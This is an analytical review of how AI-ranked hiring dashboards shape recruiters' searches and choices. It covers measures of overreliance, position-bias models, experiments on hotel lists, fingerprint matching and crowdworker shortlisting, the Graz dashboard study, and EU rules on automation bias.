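# Designing AI dashboards and ranked outputs for human selection decisions: effects on information search and overreliance

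## How an AI ranking enters a human selection decision

In an AI-assisted selection decision, software sorts, scores or summarises a set of candidates, which may be people, fingerprints or web pages, and a person then chooses among them. Recruiters choose job applicants this way, and forensic examiners, doctors and search engine users do similar tasks. A dashboard is a screen that summarises the candidates and lets the user open further levels of detail. The person usually makes the final choice, but the form of the output affects which candidates they look at. Changing the list order or score display can therefore change the person's choice, even when the underlying model stays the same.

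### From 200 applications to a shortlist of five

For example, an employer might have one vacancy and 200 applications. An AI system scores and sorts the applications, and a recruiter opens some of the profiles and shortlists five people for interview.

The software first extracts fields such as degree, languages and years of experience from each CV. If it cannot read a scanned certificate, the applicant appears to lack the qualification. The interface designer decides whether the recruiter can tell a field the applicant left blank from one the software failed to read. A model then combines the fields into a score, using weights that its developer chose. The interface designer also decides whether the recruiter sees one total or several part scores. Combining several facts into fewer scores is called aggregation, and a single number is its extreme form.

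The designer then decides how to order the applicants, who can be sorted by score, grouped into bands, or shuffled where their scores hardly differ. In a numbered list, the step from rank 5 to rank 6 looks like any other, even if the two applicants are 0.3 points apart. The designer also decides how many names fit on the first screen, whether the top five carry a "recommended" label, how many clicks it takes to get from a name to the full CV, and whether the recruiter sees the ranking before or after forming a view.

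The recruiter chooses which profiles to inspect, but the designer can influence that choice, for example by marking the profiles that nobody has opened. Search coverage is how evenly the recruiter's inspection is spread across the candidates, and search intensity is how much detailed information the recruiter opens in total. Finally, the recruiter picks five candidates. If the designer requires a written reason only for departures from the AI's order, agreeing with the AI takes less effort than departing from it.

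### Overreliance and the biases that can cause it

Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Suppose a system ranks an applicant third because it misread a three-month internship as five years of employment. A recruiter who shortlists the applicant because of that rank is overrelying on the system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. A recruiter may distrust the software and still follow it because the shortlist is due soon. The opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting AI output that is right.

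One possible cause is automation bias, in which people use an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. For example, a recruiter sees a score of 91 and does not open the CV, or opens it, notices an internship, and still decides by the score.

Status quo bias is a preference for an option because it is presented as the default or existing choice. If the dashboard opens with the top five names already ticked, recruiters feel they need a reason to remove a tick but not to leave it. *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024) argues that a ranked list can have this effect even without ticks, because recruiters may see the higher-ranked applicants as pre-selected.

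Position bias is the effect that a candidate's place in a list has on their chance of being examined or chosen, with merit held fixed. It can occur without AI, for example when a recruiter reads an alphabetical list from the top and tires before the end.

The three biases call for different remedies. Shuffling near-equal applicants might reduce position bias, but it would do little about a recruiter who reads only the score. An experimenter could separate the biases by changing one thing at a time. To test for position bias, the experimenter could move the same applicant from rank 3 to rank 30 in a list that the recruiter believes is in random order. Adding or removing the ticks would test for status quo bias. Keeping the order but telling only half of the recruiters that an AI produced it would roughly test for automation bias. On an ordinary AI-ranked dashboard, the first name is at the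 top of the screen and is both the implied default and the AI's recommendation, so clicks alone do not show why recruiters favor the first few names.

Each of these biases also differs from overreliance. A recruiter who shortlists on scores alone shows automation bias even when every score is right. A recruiter who carefully reads all 200 CVs may still make the same mistake as the software.

### Why agreement with the AI is weak evidence

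If a recruiter accepted 84% of the AI's recommendations, a manager cannot conclude from that figure that the recruiter is approving them without scrutiny.

Two hypothetical recruiters, Anna and Ben, each decide whether to invite or reject 100 applicants, and an AI recommends one option for each applicant. The AI is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. Anna follows 72 of the right recommendations and 12 of the wrong ones. Ben follows all 80 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the AI 84 times, but Anna makes 80 correct decisions and Ben makes 96.

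The simple measures show the difference between Anna and Ben. Overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the person followed. Anna followed 12 of 20 (60%), and Ben followed 4 of 20 (20%). Underreliance is the share of right recommendations that the person rejected. Anna rejected 8 of 80 (10%), and Ben rejected none.

Real figures can be as high as Anna's. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is an experiment on how the form of AI advice affects reliance. In one comparison, participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of trials without explanations and 37.7% of trials with them, so they did not override about six in ten wrong recommendations.

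Studies need to measure both overreliance and underreliance, because a design can reduce one while increasing the other. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer with one that plays devil's advocate. The devil's advocate lowered overreliance but raised underreliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. Measuring only overreliance would have made this design look successful. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 13 measured overreliance as such and only 8 measured underreliance.

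There is a further gap in the simple measures. They do not show what the person would have chosen alone. If Anna had already decided to invite an unsuitable applicant before she saw the AI's "invite", the AI did not lead her astray. For this reason many experimenters ask for a first choice, then show the advice, then ask for a final choice. Anna's 100 decisions might break down like this:

| Anna's first choice | AI recommendation | Anna's final choice | Decisions | Evidence about reliance |
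|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 | none |
| wrong | right | right | 12 | the AI corrected her |
| wrong | right | wrong | 8 | underreliance |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 8 | none |
| right | wrong | right | 8 | she resisted a wrong recommendation |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 | overreliance |

The decision-maker followed 12 wrong recommendations but changed her mind in only 4 of those cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that we can't infer reliance from cases where the first choice already matched the advice.

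*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes two measures that exclude the matching cases, and *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the advice when their first choice was wrong and the advice was right. Anna did so in 12 of 20 such cases, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person keeps their first choice when it was right and the advice was wrong, which Anna did in 8 of 12 cases, or 67%.

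The overreliance rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis defines overreliance as the number of correct first choices that the advice turned into wrong ones, divided by the number of all initial disagreements. Anna's rate is then 4 out of 32, or 12.5%, compared with 60% on the simple measure for the same behaviour. Anyone comparing rates across studies therefore has to check what the researchers divided by.

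In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to measuring reliance by whether decisions turned out right or wrong, because people could not know the outcome when they chose. Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when it disagrees with their own choice, and overreliance as following it more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would.

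The two approaches can diverge widely, as they do in Anna's case. She and the AI disagree 32 times, and the AI is right in 20 of them. If nothing in the files helps her tell the good recommendations from the bad, her best policy is to follow the AI every time. She follows it in only 16 of the 32, so by this definition she relies on it too little. By the simple measure, her overreliance rate is 60%, and her best policy would raise it to 100%.

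The objection is sound, and it limits what the simple measure can prove about a person's judgement. The measure is still useful, because an employer relying on human review needs to know what share of the AI's wrong recommendations the reviewer followed, whether or not a better reviewer or a better screen could have caught them.

Overreliance is harder to measure in hiring than in experiments. Experimenters can record people's choices before and after they see the AI's recommendation, but an ordinary dashboard doesn't record the first choice. Measuring overreliance also requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can invent applicants whose suitability they fix in advance, then measure selection quality, which is how well the chosen candidates match the most suitable ones. Employers can't do the same because they never find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

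Over-reliance is even harder to establish when the possible error is unfairness, because people may disagree about whether the output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a system whose provider promises that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The rates are 30% and 40%, a ratio of 75%, which is below the target. An employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio.

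### What skipping saves and what it hides

A recruiter who spends three minutes on each profile needs ten hours to read 200 profiles, but only one hour to read the top 20. The nine hours saved come entirely from not opening the other 180.

A recruiter is more likely to catch an error that ranks an applicant too high than one that ranks an applicant too low. The applicant with the misread internship is ranked 3rd, so the recruiter will probably open the CV and has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. The applicant with the unreadable certificate is ranked 140th. Nobody opens that profile, so the mistake is unlikely to be discovered later. In terms of the simple measure, the recruiter has accepted a wrong "reject" without ever treating it as a decision.

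Asking the recruiter to read everything would remove the blind spot, but it would also remove most of the reason for using the software. The design problem is how to divide the recruiter's limited attention. Malin and colleagues reasoned that recruiters who inspect applicants evenly are more likely to notice errors in the AI's output than recruiters who concentrate on a favoured few, and they tested this idea in a dashboard experiment in Graz. But when time is fixed, inspecting more applicants leaves less time for each. One hour divided evenly among 200 applicants is 18 seconds each, which is hardly enough to discover that a certificate is missing for a technical reason.

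### What EU law requires of the human reviewer

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Malin and colleagues interpret this as requiring a human to make the final decision. The article does not specify how many profiles the recruiter should open. Changes to the GDPR are under negotiation, according to Jackson Lewis' *Five Steps For Amended EU AI Act Compliance (Podcast)* (2026), an employment-law briefing from late November.

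The EU AI Act classes AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, as the National Law Review's *EU Nears Approval of Agreement to Delay Rules for AI Use* (2026) explains. A ranking tool may still be high-risk even if a human signs off on the final decision. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, under which the classification depends on the system's actual influence on the decision.

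Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". Under the current wording published by the European Commission, reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or trust it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. The legal term thus covers both the mental shortcut and the overreliance that may result from it.

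Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it goes far enough. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable awareness of automation bias, and a provider might treat a warning notice as sufficient. The employer controls workload and training, which also affect automation bias. The Act requires employers to assign competent and trained reviewers, but it does not mention automation bias as part of that duty. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias, though they warn that such measures could lead reviewers to discount good output.

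Enforcement would also be difficult because a single decision rarely proves automation bias. They therefore expect courts to depend on expert testimony, supported by records such as decision time stamps. A log showing that a recruiter confirmed five names in 40 seconds would be relevant evidence but, as with Anna, would not show that the names were wrong.

These oversight duties do not yet apply to hiring systems. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The new date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A ranking tool already in use before that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly on or after it. But existing tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August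 2030 even if their design does not change.

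## How a candidate's position in the list affects who is examined and chosen

Recruiters don't open most of the profiles their searches return. On a Swiss employment website, more than 450,000 searches in 2017 returned 16.9 million profiles, and recruiters opened 3.4 million of them, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *How recruiters discriminate on employment websites*. That is roughly 38 profiles listed and 8 opened per search. An applicant may be among the 8 because of merit, place in the list, or both. Researchers who study web search face the same problem of separating a result's relevance from its position, and their simplest model also applies to hiring.

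### The position-based model

The model splits a choice into two steps. The user either examines the item at a given rank or skips it, and then either chooses the examined item or passes over it. *Consistent Position Bias Estimation without Online Interventions for Learning-to-Rank* (2018) gives the formula for search results, where "chosen" means clicked:

P(chosen at rank k) = P(examined at rank k) × P(chosen once examined)

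The examination probability depends only on the rank, and the other probability depends only on the item and the query.

Suppose Clara and David are equally good applicants, and a recruiter who examines either of them shortlists that person 40% of the time. The recruiter examines the applicant at rank 1 in 90% of cases and the applicant at rank 8 in 30%. Clara, at rank 1, has a 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% chance of being shortlisted, while David, at rank 8, has a 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% chance. Even if the recruiter shortlisted David every time they examined him, his chance would be only 30%, still below Clara's. An applicant at rank 1 whom the recruiter would shortlist only about 13% of the time after examining them would have the same 12% chance as David.

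Sorting by merit can still be reasonable. *Online Learning to Rank in Stochastic Click Models* (2017) shows that if people examine items steadily less down the list, putting the most attractive items first produces the most clicks. The problem arises when the software misjudges someone, as it did the candidate at rank 140 with the unreadable certificate.

Both of the model's assumptions are simplifications. In practice, how far down people read can depend on what they have already found. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared several explanations of the resulting clicks. A model in which attention simply declines with rank fitted poorly. A "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile result, best explained clicks at the early ranks. If each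 applicant has a 40% chance of being good enough to end the search, a recruiter who reads this way reaches rank 8 only 0.6⁷ = 2.8% of the time. A recruiter who needs five names would not stop at the first good one, so a pure cascade model probably underestimates how far recruiters read when making a shortlist.

Position may also change how the recruiter judges an applicant they examine, for example if the recruiter gets tired. Alvarez, Mastropietro and Ruggieri (2025), in *The Initial Screening Order Problem*, define position bias as this effect on evaluation and study it in simulations. Rank would then affect both who is examined and how they are judged, so having recruiters open every profile would not remove the bias.

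### Why ordinary click records overstate the effect

An employer would have trouble estimating the examination rates from the dashboard's own records, because the AI is designed to put the better applicants at the top. Those applicants would get more clicks even from a recruiter who read everything.

*Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for short-term work, the probability that a user marks a recommendation as a favourite falls by about 10 percentage points from position 1 to position 16. The researchers had not randomised the order within lists, so they do not call this a causal effect. Ranking models can also confuse the effect of position with that of relevance. Some search companies train models with one component for relevance and another for whether users examine a result. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy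 on Two-Tower Models* (2024) explains that when the previous ranking was good, position is itself a strong sign of relevance, so the two components can get mixed up.

When a large language model ranks applications, the order in which it receives them can affect the ranking, so rank may not reflect merit alone. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this effect from the position bias of human users. An applicant could be disadvantaged by both, first by appearing late in the model's input and then by appearing low on the recruiter's screen.

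Showing the same candidate at different ranks separates the effect of rank from the effect of merit. In the example, David would be shortlisted 36% of the time at rank 1 and 12% at rank 8. His merit is the same in both cases and cancels out, so the threefold difference in shortlisting equals the ratio of the two examination rates. Across a whole list, random ordering makes merit equal at each rank on average.

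### Random hotel lists and reordered job applications

The travel site Expedia ran such an experiment, showing some shoppers hotels in its usual order of relevance and others hotels in random order. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 of these searches, about a third of them with random lists. Opening a hotel's page corresponds roughly to opening an applicant's profile, and booking one to shortlisting the applicant.

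Even when hotels were listed in random order, shoppers more often opened those near the top. Compared with hotels in position 21 or below, the chance of a click was 6.2 percentage points higher in positions 1 to 5, 2.7 points higher in positions 6 to 10, and 0.8 points higher in positions 16 to 20. These differences are large given that shoppers opened only about 4% of the hotels displayed. But once a shopper had opened a hotel's page, its position had no detectable effect on whether they booked it, as the position-based model implies if rank affects only examination.

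In Expedia's usual order, the higher hotels got more clicks and more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that the extra bookings per click came from those hotels suiting shoppers better. Someone with only the records from the usual order could have mistaken them for an effect of position on the final decision.

Shoppers might open the top hotels because going further down takes effort, or because they assume the site has put the best ones first. To test this, Ursu used the fact that Expedia often reserved slots 5, 11, 17 and 23 for advertisements for unnamed discounted hotels. An advertisement in slot 5 moves the fifth hotel down to slot 6 without changing its rank among the hotels. Shoppers opened that hotel less often when this happened, and Ursu concludes that effort explains the position effect. Ursu estimates the average cost of moving down one position at $1.92 in the journal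 version (Ursu, 2018), compared with $2.64 in the dissertation.

I would be cautious about extending this to hiring.

 

The advertisement test covers only a one-slot shift, so shoppers' beliefs about the order could still explain part of the much larger gap between the top and bottom of the page. Those beliefs may matter more on a dashboard where the list is labeled as AI-ranked. The Expedia data also contain only searches with at least one click, so they leave out shoppers who looked at the list and gave up.

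Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, found a similar pattern in an experiment with real employers. They studied an online marketplace for remote work where applicants could bid for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. The platform randomly decided which employers saw the reordered list, and only some of those employers saw a label saying that the application was sponsored.

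Applicants who bid for a higher rank were about twice as likely to be hired as other applicants even when the employer saw the original order, because they were stronger or better matched to the job. After removing this difference, Filippas and colleagues estimate that the higher rank raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 32.5%, and that the "sponsored" label added another 8.3 percentage points to that increase. Sponsored applicants got more interviews, but employers were no more likely to hire them after interviewing them.

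Employers who saw the reordered lists did not make more hires overall, so the sponsored applicants gained work at the expense of others. Filippas and colleagues found no detectable difference in how the hired workers performed. Two things limit the comparison with an AI ranking. The applicants who moved up had chosen to pay for it, and a weak applicant might gain less from the same move. Employers also judge applicants before inviting them to interview, so the extra interviews could have come from employers opening more of these applications or from rating them more highly.

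### Fingerprint lists in which examiners must check every candidate

If rank affects choices mainly by influencing who gets examined, it should matter much less when people have to examine everyone. Fingerprint matching comes close to testing this. Police software compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of similar prints, and a human examiner decides whether any match.

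In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) gave 23 working examiners 160 marks, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidate prints. The examiners believed they were doing routine casework. Dror and Wertheim placed the true match at the very top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom of the list, or left it out, and gave different examiners different versions for the same mark. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every print, which came to 55,200 comparisons.

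Fingerprint examiners failed to identify the true match in 26.2% of cases when it was at the very top of the list, 28.3% when it was near the top, 31.3% when it was near the bottom, and 26.3% when it was at the very bottom. These differences were not statistically significant. This result fits the position-based model, since the procedure made the examination rate nearly the same at every rank. The support is only indirect, because fingerprint examiners also differ from recruiters in having expert training and a question with a definite answer.

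Examiners can still look at one print more carefully than another. They spent longer on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when it was elsewhere. Shorter comparisons went with more errors, especially below the top position. Dror and Wertheim conclude that a low rank leads examiners to hurry and so miss matches. This is plausible, but Dror and Wertheim did not assign the comparison times. Because position affected how long examiners took, comparing errors at equal times does not compare similar cases. The overall miss rates avoid this problem, and they hardly changed with position. In a later experiment with new prints, which also altered the displayed scores, Dror and Wertheim found no significant overall effect of the match's position on either misses or comparison time. Their final statistical model did link position to misses, but the link depended on comparison time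 and the scores, and some estimates contradicted their predictions.

They also found that false identifications, where an examiner declared a match with the wrong print, clustered in the first two positions. The effect of position can't be separated from that of similarity here, because the researchers moved the true match but left the other prints in the software's order of similarity, which put the most misleading ones near the top. Dror and Wertheim reply that some examiners picked a wrong print even though the true match was lower in the same list. That shows the examiners missed a better candidate, but the wrong print's similarity could still have caused the mistake. There were also only 49 false identifications, and 37 of them came from lists where the examiner had declared more than one match, which may have been a misclick.

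### How the task and the screen change shortlisting

The hotel and marketplace experiments changed the order of a list but not the design of the screen around it. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (2025), Fabris, Rus and colleagues varied both. They created 200 fictional applicants, 20 for each of ten jobs, including warehouse specialist and frontend developer, and recruited 142 crowdworkers in Europe to shortlist applicants for all ten jobs.

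Each participant worked under one of 16 combinations of task and interface. The list had 10 or 20 applicants, and the participant had to choose one or three of them. The profiles were either fully visible or collapsed, with a button to show earlier jobs and education. Half the participants read that an AI had selected the applicants, and the other half read nothing about how the list was made.

The ranking method changed from job to job. One method sorted applicants by fitness, which was the average rating from three other crowdworkers who saw the profiles without names, employers or schools. The other two methods split the applicants into a European and a non-European list, sorted each by fitness, and merged them. At each step of the merge, the "discriminatory" method took the next applicant from the European list with 80% probability, and the "positive action" method with 20%. After dropping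 participants who failed an attention check, Fabris and colleagues had more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes.

They measured how far down the list people chose with the mean normalized rank:

mean normalized rank = (1/|E|) × Σ r̄ᵢ / (nᵢ − 1)

E is the set of experimental conditions, r̄ᵢ is the average rank of the applicants shortlisted in condition i, and nᵢ is the number of applicants shown. Ranks start from 0, so the result runs from 0 (always the top applicant) to 1 (always the bottom one). For example, a participant who shortlists the first, third and fifth of ten applicants has an average rank of (0 + 2 + 4) / 3 = 2. Dividing by the last applicant's rank, 9, gives 0.22. Choices spread evenly over the list would give 0.5.

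| Factor | Conditions compared | Mean normalized rank | Choices from the bottom half | p-value for the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in fitness among applicants | small / large | 0.34 / 0.25 | 31% / 18% | < 0.0001 |
| Profile details | expanded / collapsed | 0.31 / 0.29 | 27% / 22% | 0.0007 |
| Number of applicants | 10 / 20 | 0.32 / 0.28 | 26% / 23% | 0.06 |
| Length of shortlist | 3 / 1 | 0.31 / 0.28 | 26% / 23% | 0.07 |
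| AI mentioned | no / yes | 0.30 / 0.29 | 25% / 24% | 0.4 |

Participants favoured the top of the list in every condition. Fabris and colleagues interpret the table as showing what strengthens or weakens position bias, with differences in fitness as the strongest factor. But the lists were partly ordered by merit, so not all of the preference for the top is bias.

For the jobs with large differences in fitness, the pool of 20 had 8 strong applicants, 4 middling ones and 8 weak ones. If the list is in order of fitness, a participant who reads every profile and always picks a strong applicant will never choose from the bottom half, because all 8 strong applicants are in the top half. With the other two ranking methods, at most about half of the strong applicants are in the bottom half. If the three methods are equally common, this participant would make at most about a third of their choices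 from the bottom half, even with no position bias. The observed 18% should therefore be compared with a figure between 0% and about 33%, and the experiment does not establish how much of the shortfall from 50%, if any, is position bias.

The 31% for the other jobs is better evidence. Fabris and colleagues designed all 20 applicants for each of those jobs to be about equally suitable, so an unbiased participant's figure should be closer to 50%. But crowdworkers' ratings determined the order, and participants may have noticed the same small differences between applicants as the raters did. Showing these applicants in random order would have separated the effect of position from the effect of those differences.

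Candidate merit is less likely to confound the comparison between expanded and collapsed profiles, because both groups saw the same jobs and ranking methods. Participants chose from the bottom half of the list 27% of the time with expanded profiles and 22% with collapsed ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because expanded profiles require more scrolling. Clicking seems to have been a greater obstacle than scrolling, which is consistent with Ursu's explanation that effort drives the position effect.

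Fabris and colleagues recommend showing expanded profiles by default. Their results support this if the goal is to have lower-ranked applicants chosen more often, but the researchers do not report whether the choices were better. Participants who were overwhelmed by the text and picked at random would also have chosen more often from the bottom half. The researchers also report whom participants shortlisted but not whose profiles they opened, which the Graz dashboard experiment recorded directly.

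Mentioning AI made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that people ignore an AI's ranking, because the participants who read about AI were told only that it had selected "the top n candidates" out of 100 applicants, not that it had put them in order. That wording could even have suggested that everyone on the list was good. The participants who read nothing about AI may also have assumed that the list was sorted.

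Interviews with 12 recruiters make that more likely. They talked through their choices while using a list of ten applicants ranked by fitness for the job. The profiles were collapsed, and the list didn't mention AI. Most recruiters assumed that the order reflected years of experience or the number of matching skills. Most also read from the top down, and some used the first strong applicant as a benchmark for the rest. Four said that neither rank nor demographic information would affect their choice, and one said, "I'll have to look at all the profiles". When the interviewers later showed them lists that favoured one group, five recruiters stressed that a top position matters a lot when time is short. The recruiters had shown interest in a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so they may have been more alert to these problems than most recruiters.

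### Why equal exposure did not lead to equal shortlisting

Exposure is the attention a candidate can expect because of their rank. Many researchers try to make rankings fair by balancing exposure between groups. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) restates their argument that top-ranked candidates get more of the recruiter's attention whether or not they are hired. Fabris and colleagues tested whether equal exposure leads to equal shortlisting.

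The shortlisting gap is the difference between the two groups' shortlisting rates, divided by the higher rate. If recruiters shortlist 20% of European applicants and 15% of non-European ones, the gap is 5 / 20 = 0.25. When the list was in order of fitness, exposure was nearly equal, but the gap was 0.12 in favour of Europeans. The discriminatory order increased it to 0.22. The positive action order gave non-Europeans as much extra exposure as the discriminatory order gave Europeans, but it reduced the gap to 0.01, which made outcomes roughly equal rather than favouring non-Europeans.

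The position-based model explains how groups with equal exposure can still be shortlisted at different rates. Exposure measures only how often recruiters examine applicants, and recruiters may choose one group more often than another after examining them. For example, if a recruiter examines each of two applicants 90% of the time, then shortlists one in 40% of those cases and the other in 30%, their chances of being shortlisted are 36% and 27%.

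The difference in this experiment came from recent migrants, who made up half of the non-European applicants and had worked and studied abroad. Participants shortlisted 12% of them, compared with 17% of the Europeans. The other half had foreign names but European jobs and schools, and participants shortlisted 18% of them. Fabris and colleagues had given the recent migrants equivalent qualifications but described those qualifications in less common terms. Even raters who could not see names or organisations scored the migrants' profiles lower, at 3.04 out of 5 compared with 3.26 for Europeans, so the unfamiliar wording seems to explain part of the gap. Participants' reactions to foreign employers and schools may also contribute, as may the lower ranks that resulted from the lower ratings. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

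Fabris and colleagues also report that the ranking method mattered much more where position bias was high. In those cases the gap was 0.41 with the discriminatory order and 0.02 with positive action, compared with 0.04 and 0.00 where position bias was low. They define high-bias cases as those with a large mean normalized rank, but by their formula a large value means that people chose further down the list. The results make sense only if the high-bias cases are those with a small mean normalized rank, so the definition is probably a wording error.

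A more serious problem with this comparison is that the researchers sorted the cases into high and low bias using the same choices they then compared. Participants who choose from the top of a list will mostly choose Europeans if mostly Europeans are ranked there, so part of the difference between 0.41 and 0.04 comes from the sorting itself. That does not explain the asymmetry, though. If only position had mattered, the positive action order should have produced a gap of around −0.41 in the high-bias cases, but the gap was 0.02. An employer who re-ranks applicants to make their exposure fairer would still need to check who ends up on the shortlist.

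## What people open on a ranked hiring dashboard

Researchers at the University of Graz logged every click people made on a ranked hiring dashboard. Their two papers describe the same 93 participants, so neither replicates the other. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether certain instructions and score formats make people check the dashboard's ratings more thoroughly. Malin and colleagues studied how people divided their attention among the applicants.

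*Künstliche Intelligenz in der Personalauswahl* (Thalmann, Malin and colleagues, 2021), a German-language report for Austria's public employment service, gives results for 60 people who did the same tasks on the same dashboard. They are probably the first 60 or so participants in the same experiment, but the report includes some figures that the later papers omit.

### Ten applicants and three planted errors

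Nine in ten participants were full-time students, most of them in psychology, and their average age was 23. Ten participants had some experience in human resources. The researchers asked all participants to imagine they were recruiters filling two posts, first the head of a marketing department and then the branch manager of a psychosocial facility. For each post, participants read a printed job description, chose the five most suitable of ten applicants, and ranked them. They could spend up to ten minutes on each task.

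The dashboard was a clickable mock-up with no AI behind it, which meant that everyone saw the same ratings. It had three levels:

| Level | Content | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten applicants in ranked order, with ratings and a few keywords from each CV | 1 |
| 2, profile | one applicant's education, work experience and personality traits | 10 |
| 2, detail | a chart comparing one applicant with the job's requirements on education, abilities or personality | 30 |
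| 3 | one applicant's chat with a chatbot that asked personality questions | 10 |

The researchers planted three errors in each task. The dashboard rated two applicants too high although they did not meet an essential requirement, and it rated one too low because it had supposedly failed to recognise the Austrian degree title "Magister". The information needed to discover these errors was not on level 1 but was on the level 2 pages.

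Five of the ten applicants were suitable by design, so each participant could make between 0 and 5 correct choices. Picking five names at random would give 2.5 correct choices on average. If both overrated applicants were in the dashboard's top five, someone who copied the top five would get 3 right.

In the instruction texts that Kupfer and colleagues print, only the version with an error warning mentions artificial intelligence. Participants who got no warning read that the dashboard "assesses applicants' suitability", and some may have thought of it as ordinary software, although Malin and colleagues report that all participants believed an AI had processed the applications.

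### How the researchers measured search

Malin and colleagues recorded each participant's clicks in each task, which produced 186 records that they call decision paths. For each record, they measured search coverage by counting how often the participant viewed each of the ten applicants and taking the standard deviation of those counts. Zero means that the participant viewed every applicant equally often, and higher values mean that the views were less evenly spread. They measured search intensity by counting level 2 and level 3 views separately. Selection quality was the share of chosen applicants who were suitable, so choosing one unsuitable applicant among five gives 0.8.

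Suppose Emma and Felix each make 20 level 2 views. Emma views all ten applicants twice, while Felix views the top five four times each and ignores the rest. Their search intensity is the same, but Emma's coverage value is 0 and Felix's is about 2.

But the published results do not fit this scale. The regression predicts about 65 level 2 views for a participant with perfectly even coverage, and 278 fewer for each one-point increase in the coverage value. For Felix, whose value is 2, it would predict about −490 views. The results do fit if the researchers first divided each applicant's views by the participant's total. Felix's value is then about 0.1, and the regression predicts 37 views for someone with his coverage.

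If the measure uses shares, coverage and intensity are partly linked by arithmetic. Someone who opens only three profiles, once each, has a coverage value of about 0.15 because the other seven applicants got no views. Nobody can spread fewer than ten views evenly over ten applicants. Part of the relationship between even search and intensive search therefore follows from the definitions and doesn't need a psychological explanation.

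### Most people opened nearly everyone or no one

In 31 of the 186 decision paths, the participant never went beyond level 1. Thirteen people did this in both tasks, and five only in the first. All 31 selections contained at least one error. This was almost inevitable, because level 1 lacked the information needed to spot the errors and only a lucky guess could have avoided them.

These 31 cases are the clearest evidence of automation bias in the experiment, because the participants chose candidates using only the ratings and keywords. Some may have wanted to finish quickly, since psychology students received course credit for taking part. In the sample of 60, the fastest participant spent 31 seconds on the second task, while the average was almost seven minutes. This behaviour may be more common than the experiment suggests, because Kupfer and colleagues removed four people who had responded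 unusually fast in both tasks.

Malin and colleagues sorted the other 155 paths by hand into a "homogeneous" pattern, in which people spread their detailed views evenly over the applicants, and a "heterogeneous" pattern, in which they concentrated on one or a few. The patterns differ in degree, and the statistical analysis treats them that way.

The averages that Kupfer and colleagues report imply that almost everyone who opened any profiles opened nearly all of them, a pattern neither paper discusses. The 93 participants opened an average of 7.7 of the ten profiles in the first task and 8.4 in the second. These averages include the people who opened none, 18 in the first task and 13 in the second, so the remaining participants must have averaged about 9.5 and 9.7 profiles.

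Participants in the Graz experiment had ten minutes for ten applicants, so they could easily open every profile. On the Swiss employment website, by contrast, recruiters opened only about one in five of the profiles listed. The Graz experiment therefore provides little evidence about which applicants people skip when they cannot read everything, which is the main concern with a list of 200.

### Why people returned to the top-ranked applicant

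Malin and colleagues' main evidence for status quo bias is which applicant each participant viewed most often, measured by views of the applicants' level 2 and level 3 pages. The applicant at rank 1 was the most viewed for 36 participants in the first task and 20 in the second, while an even spread would have given each rank about nine. Applicants at ranks 8 to 10 got the least attention. In both tasks, the distribution was more uneven than would be likely by chance (p < 0.001).

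The paper calls the 36 and the 20 "views", but by its own definition they are numbers of people. They also don't measure whether participants ignored any applicants. A participant who opened all ten profiles and went back to the first one twice would count towards rank 1. Malin and colleagues suggest that the lowest-ranked applicants are the most likely to be overlooked. That is plausible with 200 applicants, but in this experiment people who looked at any profiles usually looked at the lowest-ranked ones too.

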